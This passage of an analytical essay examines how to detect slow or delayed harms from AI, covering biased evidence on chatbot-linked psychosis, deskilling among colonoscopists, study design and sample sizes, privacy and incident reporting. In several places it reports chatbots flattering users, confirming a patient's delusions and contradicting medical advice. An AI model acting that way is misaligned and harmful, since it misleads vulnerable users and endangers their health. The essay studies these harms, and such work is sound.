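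Doctors are also starting to ask patients about chatbot use. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, urges colleagues to do so, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* offers a structured way to ask. This is sensible care, but it changes what gets recorded. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that a study of Danish psychiatric notes found 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots, including 38 with potentially harmful consequences. Aarhus University's *New research* says that notes of possible harm clearly increased over time. The increase may reflect more harm, more chatbot use, or more doctors asking.

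If doctors ask psychotic patients about chatbots but not patients with broken legs, chatbot use will appear to be associated with psychosis. Asking the same patients repeatedly can add to the error. Vilensky and colleagues cite a study of Gulf War veterans in which repeated questioning could raise reported exposures by 13%. Chatbot logs could correct such errors if they still exist and investigators also check them for people who are well.

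News reports are an even less reliable guide to causes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three reports of suicide or attempted suicide in which the family or clinicians believed that a chatbot had played a part. A family may well be right, but journalists are unlikely to hear of a similar death in which nobody checked whether the person had been using a chatbot.

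### Dismissing the early cases

The opposite mistake is to ignore a case because it proves nothing. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence so far "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". That is a fair conclusion to draw from case reports, but case reports could not have established this even if chatbots were causing a great deal of psychosis. In Sheffield, doctors could dismiss patients as neurasthenic because their first illness had been mild, but some of those patients had brain damage.

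Finding another cause for an illness does not rule out harm from a chatbot either. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania it attributes to drugs. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. If he delayed treatment as a result, the chatbot could have prolonged an illness he would have had anyway.

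At Vanderbilt, the raters judged that AI had mainly amplified existing problems in 18 of the 28 patients. A study of harm should include these cases, but not count them as illnesses that AI created. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other two groups. This may be because chatbots are most dangerous early in the illness, or because doctors ask more closely about what preceded a first episode.

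Østergaard suggested in 2023, before most of the early cases appeared, that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. This is one reason to take the cases seriously, because a prediction made in advance is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. It isn't strong evidence here, though, because people who have heard a prediction may look harder for cases that fit it.

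Patients can also hide the evidence without meaning to. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, some tell a doctor that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. The doctor then records the chatbot use as an ordinary habit and has no reason to suspect that the patient has discussed a persecutor with the chatbot every night for a month.

Which mistake is more likely depends on the harm. Psychosis linked to chatbots has a name, dramatic stories and doctors looking for it, so there is now a serious risk of blaming chatbots for cases they did not cause. Lost skill and gradual isolation have few striking cases, so the greater danger is that nobody connects them with AI.

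### A precedent chosen because someone found it

A critic could object that the comparison rests on a biased selection of cases. Historians can write about postencephalitic parkinsonism, the diethylstilbestrol cancers and the narcolepsy after Pandemrix because physicians recognised them. Late harms that nobody noticed have left no such literature, so the known cases cannot show how often medicine misses them.

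The objection is right about frequency, since known cases could be badly misleading. Suppose there have been 100 late harms, of which 20 were conspicuous and 80 were small increases in common illnesses. If doctors found 18 of the conspicuous ones and only four of the others, 78 would have gone unnoticed. A historian would then know of 22 late harms, more than four-fifths of them conspicuous, and might conclude that late harms usually stand out.

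Nobody knows how many delayed harms go unrecognised, but the known cases are probably skewed toward harms that are rare, severe and unlike anything else, because these are easier to find. The four years or so that physicians took to accept postencephalitic parkinsonism therefore cannot be used to estimate how long it would take to recognise a typical slow harm from AI.

The objection applies less to evidence from within the epidemic. Main's Glasgow series shows that a one-year follow-up can miss most of a late harm, regardless of how the epidemic was chosen as an example. The series is small, but the claim is only that this can happen.

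The bias strengthens the argument that a slight loss of judgement among people who rely on AI should be harder to find than parkinsonism was. Parkinsonism in a person of 25 is unusually conspicuous for a delayed illness, yet physicians took years to recognise it and never fully agreed on its cause. Investigators now have computers, linked registers and better statistics, which could make up for some of the difficulty, but only where someone has recorded both the use of AI and the outcome.

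Selection also hides false alarms. Doctors must have suspected many late harms that turned out not to exist, but few people write histories of those. Poskanzer and Schwab's theory is an exception, perhaps because it made a prediction that could be checked by a set date. They called their projection "only an interesting exercise", and it took about twenty years to show that it was wrong.

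## What surveillance for delayed AI harms would require

Claims about slow harm from AI are harder to check than Poskanzer and Schwab's prediction was, because hardly anyone is collecting the evidence. Parikh and colleagues report that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes, and that nobody has set up long-term cohorts to do so. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst who advises the US Congress, suggests that Congress could fund long studies of chatbots, since most of the evidence comes from short studies or from the companies that make them. Researchers have tried most parts of a long-term surveillance system, but separately and on a small scale.

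### From a record of use to a comparison group

Surveillance would start with a dated record of which model and version each person used, for how long and for what broad purpose. Without it, investigators would have to rely on people's memories, as doctors did when they asked patients with parkinsonism about old fevers. The record need not include conversations. One line a day, with the version, the minutes of use and a category such as "schoolwork" or "emotional support", comes to fewer than 2,000 lines per person in five years. The company's software would have to assign the category before it deleted the conversation.

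A harm first measured long after exposure may have begun much earlier. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up a five-week experiment from 2024 with a survey a year later, which 114 of the 149 participants answered. Those who had been more strongly motivated to use AI, whether for company, escape, fun or practical help, reported more difficulty controlling their use. Turning to AI to manage feelings explained much more of this link than how often they used it. But the study measured problematic use only in the later survey, so some participants may already have had the problem in 2024.

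Some studies end too soon to detect delayed harms, as Glasgow's one-year review did. Researchers can address this by recruiting a cohort of people who agree to years of follow-up, but they have to plan for it from the start. Suh and colleagues could invite only people who had agreed in 2024 to further contact, and they asked for separate consent to link the new answers to the old ones.

Researchers should also choose the outcomes before they see the data. Otherwise they may check dozens of conditions and report the one that happened to increase. The outcome should be a harm rather than heavy use, since a novelist who works with a chatbot for six hours a day may be well. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study, which nobody has yet run, of adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no history of depression. Researchers would track their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and phone logs, and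 count a new case of depression when someone scored 11 or more on a standard questionnaire or received a diagnosis.

Linking participants to health, school or employment records lets researchers track outcomes even when people stop answering surveys. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used Norway's national colonoscopy register in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The register contained doctors' findings for all 5,013 examinations analysed, but only 46.7% of the patients returned a questionnaire. However, existing records rarely measure skill. To do so, a school register would need to include results from an exam that pupils sat without AI.

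Staggered release gives a system to some people earlier than others, so those still waiting form a comparison group. If a company gave a new model to randomly chosen accounts in January and to the rest in April, the comparison would reveal harms that appear within three months. After five years, though, one group would have used the model for 60 months and the other for 57, and a slow harm would look almost the same in both. The delay has to be about as long as the harm takes to develop. Chatbot companies are unlikely to hold back a product for years, but hospitals and schools could adopt one in stages.

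### A five-year study of colonoscopy

Doctors who perform colonoscopies are a good group to study because hospitals already record what they find and there is conflicting evidence on whether AI erodes their skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects critics' objections to the Polish study that reported such a loss, including that it did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

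In the Norwegian trial, 13 doctors worked without an AI tool, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the tool and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

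This is less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors examined very few patients in the last phase. One of them, whom Pedersen and colleagues counted as having lost skill, found polyps in 3 of 17 patients. One more patient with a polyp would have put that doctor above the starting rate.

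A larger study could settle the question. Suppose a country's hospitals plan to introduce such a tool in 2028.

| Period | Early group | Waiting group |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No tool; at least 100 examinations | The same |
| 2028 to 2030 | Tool on for every examination | No tool |
| January to June 2031 | Tool off for 100 examinations | No tool; 100 examinations |
| July to December 2031 | Tool off for another 100 examinations | Tool on |

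A lottery within each hospital would assign doctors to the two groups. The main comparison would come in early 2031, when both groups work unaided. By then the early group would have relied on the tool for three years, whereas the Polish doctors did about half of their examinations without it. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that any loss may fade once the tool is gone. The last six months would test this, because a doctor who was merely out of practice should improve over the second 100 examinations.

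Only experienced doctors would take part. In Norway the tool raised less experienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while it was on, so making trainees wait more than three years for it could harm their patients. Trainees need a separate study with shorter delays. A Greek trial listed by Syfrah (2026) randomly assigns trainees to learn with or without AI first, but its planned enrolment is only ten and it will finish in July 2027.

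The main outcome would be the share of unaided examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, confirmed under the microscope. Researchers would calculate this from hospital and pathology records. They would also record each patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, the number of adenomas, and the time spent looking.

van Toledo, IJspeert and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of an E-learning resource on endoscopists’ proximal serrated polyp detection rate*, used Dutch screening records in this way to test a one-hour online course. Doctors who took the course raised their detection of one kind of polyp from 13.6% to 17.1%. Doctors who did not take it also improved, from 13.8% to 15.4%. Without the second group, van Toledo and colleagues would have credited the course with nearly twice its probable effect.

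#### How many doctors?

Suppose the study should detect a fall from 28% to 24%, which would leave 40 more patients in every 1,000 with no adenoma found. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

2.8² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.04² = 1,882 examinations.

This assumes that examinations are independent, but results from the same doctor tend to be similar. *Improvement of participation rate in colorectal cancer (CRC) screening*, a trial protocol, gives the standard correction, which is to multiply by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ, typically between 0.001 and 0.05, measures this similarity. The table uses *m* = 100 and allows for 40% of the doctors to drop out.

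| ρ | Examinations per group | Doctors who must finish, per group | Doctors to recruit, per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,814 | 29 | 49 |
| 0.02 | 5,608 | 57 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 11,198 | 112 | 187 |

Van Toledo and colleagues assumed 0.005. That looks too low here, because the experienced Norwegian doctors' starting rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%. Adjusting for each doctor's rate in 2027 would remove much of this variation, so 0.02 is a reasonable middle value. The study would then recruit 190 doctors, ten times as many as the Polish study.

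The allowance for dropout is also realistic. Van Toledo and colleagues planned for 20% dropout but lost a third of the 175 doctors they randomised, because 32 never signed the consent form and 27 performed too few examinations.

#### Updates to the software

Pedersen and colleagues used one version of the software for more than three and a half years. Researchers planning a five-year study should expect updates, and hospitals should not refuse a safety fix to keep the software unchanged. The device would record its version at each examination. Researchers would run every new version on the same 500 recorded examinations, in which experts had already marked the growths. If a new version finds about as many growths as the old one, with about as many false alarms, they can treat both as the same exposure. If it finds many more growths, they should analyse the periods before and after the update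 separately.

#### What result would trigger action?

The hospitals should agree on this before the study begins. If 57 doctors in each group finish, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 2.8 percentage points.

| Early group's rate in 2031, compared with the waiting group's | Interpretation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lower by 2.8 points or more | Probably a real loss | Schedule regular sessions without the tool, then test again |
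| Lower by 1.2 to 2.8 points | Unresolved | Extend the study |
| Lower by less than 1.2 points, or higher | A loss of four points is unlikely | Carry on, with occasional checks |

Waiting for an observed fall of four points would be a mistake, because the study would show a smaller fall about half the time if the true fall were exactly four.

### Published proposals

Williams and Scurrell propose the broadest recent plan, which divides life into six stages, from early childhood to 65 and over, and calls for three tiers of outside evaluation. Simulated users with different vulnerabilities would test a system continuously. Specialists, such as child psychologists or experts on ageing, would investigate any problems found. Monitors would then watch the system in real use, with a separate baseline for each age group, because longer sessions may be healthy in adults but a sign of dependence in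 adolescents. Evaluators would need accreditation and could not depend financially on the companies they evaluated.

Nobody has tested whether these tiers would catch different problems, and the paper gives no sample sizes or length of follow-up. Williams and Scurrell also acknowledge that monitors could confuse the effects of age with those of generation. A person who is 70 today first used a chatbot late in life, while a person who is 70 in 2080 may have used one since childhood, so age would not explain a difference in how they respond.

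*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) proposes following a cohort of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The cohort could show whether agents become less reliable over time, but not what happens to the people who use them.

Other proposals concern which incidents must be reported and who should receive the reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would make reporting mandatory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for the rest, because a broad duty could overwhelm regulators with low-quality reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would instead extend Europe's reporting duty to all kinds of incidents and have governments support independent databases as a check on companies. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends an independent body to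 receive reports and suggests a safety board to investigate major incidents.

Aviation has tried much of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) attributes part of aviation's success to keeping airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate, since otherwise airlines tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that European aviation rules also make reporting mandatory, remove names from reports and protect people from punishment.

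These schemes would help with sudden failures and with slow harms that someone already suspects, but much less with harms that nobody has noticed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) accepts that companies may be unable to detect widely spread effects and would have to rely on reports from the people affected. The paper also leaves open how to count a harm that one model spreads thinly across many people.

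### Privacy, company data and cost

A register of who uses chatbots for emotional support could itself do harm. People might avoid a chatbot they found helpful if they thought an insurer could see the record. Even without the text of conversations, a record of a sudden rise in night-time use before a hospital admission reveals a lot about a person.

An intermediary can reduce this risk. The company sends it usage records, the health service sends it diagnoses, and it links the two and removes the names before researchers see the data. In the Dutch trial, staff at the national public health institute did this job, removing all identifying details of patients and doctors. Someone who already knows a few facts about a person may still recognise them in the data. The law would also have to bar employers, insurers and the police from seeing it. In the colonoscopy study, hospitals should see results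 for groups of doctors but not for individuals, or the doctors with most to fear would refuse to join.

Asking for consent protects people but changes who takes part. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) warns that long studies are biased towards people willing to join, lose many participants, and may change how people behave because they know they are being watched. Norway's register handles this by including patients unless they opt out, while the doctors in the trial gave consent. An opt-out rule is easier to defend for polyp counts than for records of what people tell a chatbot.

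Companies may refuse to supply the data. Parikh and colleagues want governments to make them share it with independent researchers. A 2017 British law provides a precedent. As Stein and colleagues note, it lets the national statistics office require businesses to supply data. Voluntary agreements would be quicker, but the companies with the most worrying data might share the least. In some settings, researchers can collect data without the companies' help. A hospital can log its own software, and a volunteer's phone can record how long each app is open, but neither method reliably shows which version of a chatbot answered.

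The cost depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suh and colleagues paid their participants $20 each, or $2,280 in all. The colonoscopy study would use examinations that hospitals perform anyway, so most of the money would go to coordination and data. Detecting a 2% rise in a common illness would cost more, because researchers would need records on about a million users and as many non-users. Public bodies may struggle to pay for that. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in the AI company Anthropic.

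### False alarms

More surveillance will produce more false alarms. In the colonoscopy study, a harmless tool would have a one-in-40 chance of triggering action. If researchers ran similar studies of 20 harmless tools, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%.

Running a second study before any drastic step would help, because a harmless tool would fail both studies only about once in 1,600 times. But a tool that caused a four-point fall would have only a 64% chance of failing both, so requiring two failures before taking any action would let more than a third of such tools pass. The strength of evidence required should therefore depend on the response. One failed study is enough to justify regular practice without the tool, which takes few resources and is easy to stop. Withdrawing a tool that helps some doctors find cancers should require more evidence.

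### Models retired before the results arrive

The follow-up by Suh and colleagues appeared in November 2026 and covers people who tried ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Pi in the summer of 2024. Critics can fairly ask how well a result about old models applies to new ones.

A finding about one model should apply to its successor if the successor still has whatever caused the harm. If doctors lose skill because a tool does their searching, a successor that searches equally well should have much the same effect, whoever makes it. A successor that shows nothing until the doctor has finished looking might not. Similarly, a student who lets a chatbot write every essay misses the practice whichever model does the writing, and a better model may make matters worse by leaving the student less to correct.

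Findings about a chatbot's manner are less likely to apply to later models. If a flattering model made people lonelier, that would be weak evidence that a successor that often disagrees with them would do the same.

Quick tests can help connect old results with new models. Pedersen and colleagues mention a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when an AI tool was on. Researchers could test each new version for this effect in days, but they could rely on the result only after the long study had shown that the doctors whose eyes moved least went on to lose the most skill.

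Late results also matter to the people who used the old model. Long after doctors stopped prescribing diethylstilbestrol in pregnancy, they were still diagnosing cancers in the daughters of women who had taken it, and those daughters needed to know that they were at risk.

### Quick remedies or long studies?

Some people would spend the money on resilience and quick remedies first. A hospital that can switch off a faulty system and carry on without it is protected against many failures, including ones nobody has predicted, while a five-year study may answer one question about one product. OpenAI dealt with its flattering update in days, without a cohort study. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes regulating AI companions with the tools used for drugs and medical devices.

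This is a good argument where harm is sudden or easy to see, but a slow harm may give nobody a reason to act. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a year-long study of AI in cancer care. By the ninth month, at least three of the specialists who plan radiation doses admitted they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. A hospital administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" The specialists were reporting impressions rather than measurements of their skill, and the administrator had no measurements either. A recall system would not have helped, because nobody had grounds for a recall.

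When chatbots endanger people in crisis, emergency remedies should probably come first, since people could die during a five-year wait for better evidence. To remedy lost skill and study it at the same time, hospitals could introduce regular sessions without AI in half of their departments this year and in the other half three years later, and test both groups just before the second half begins.
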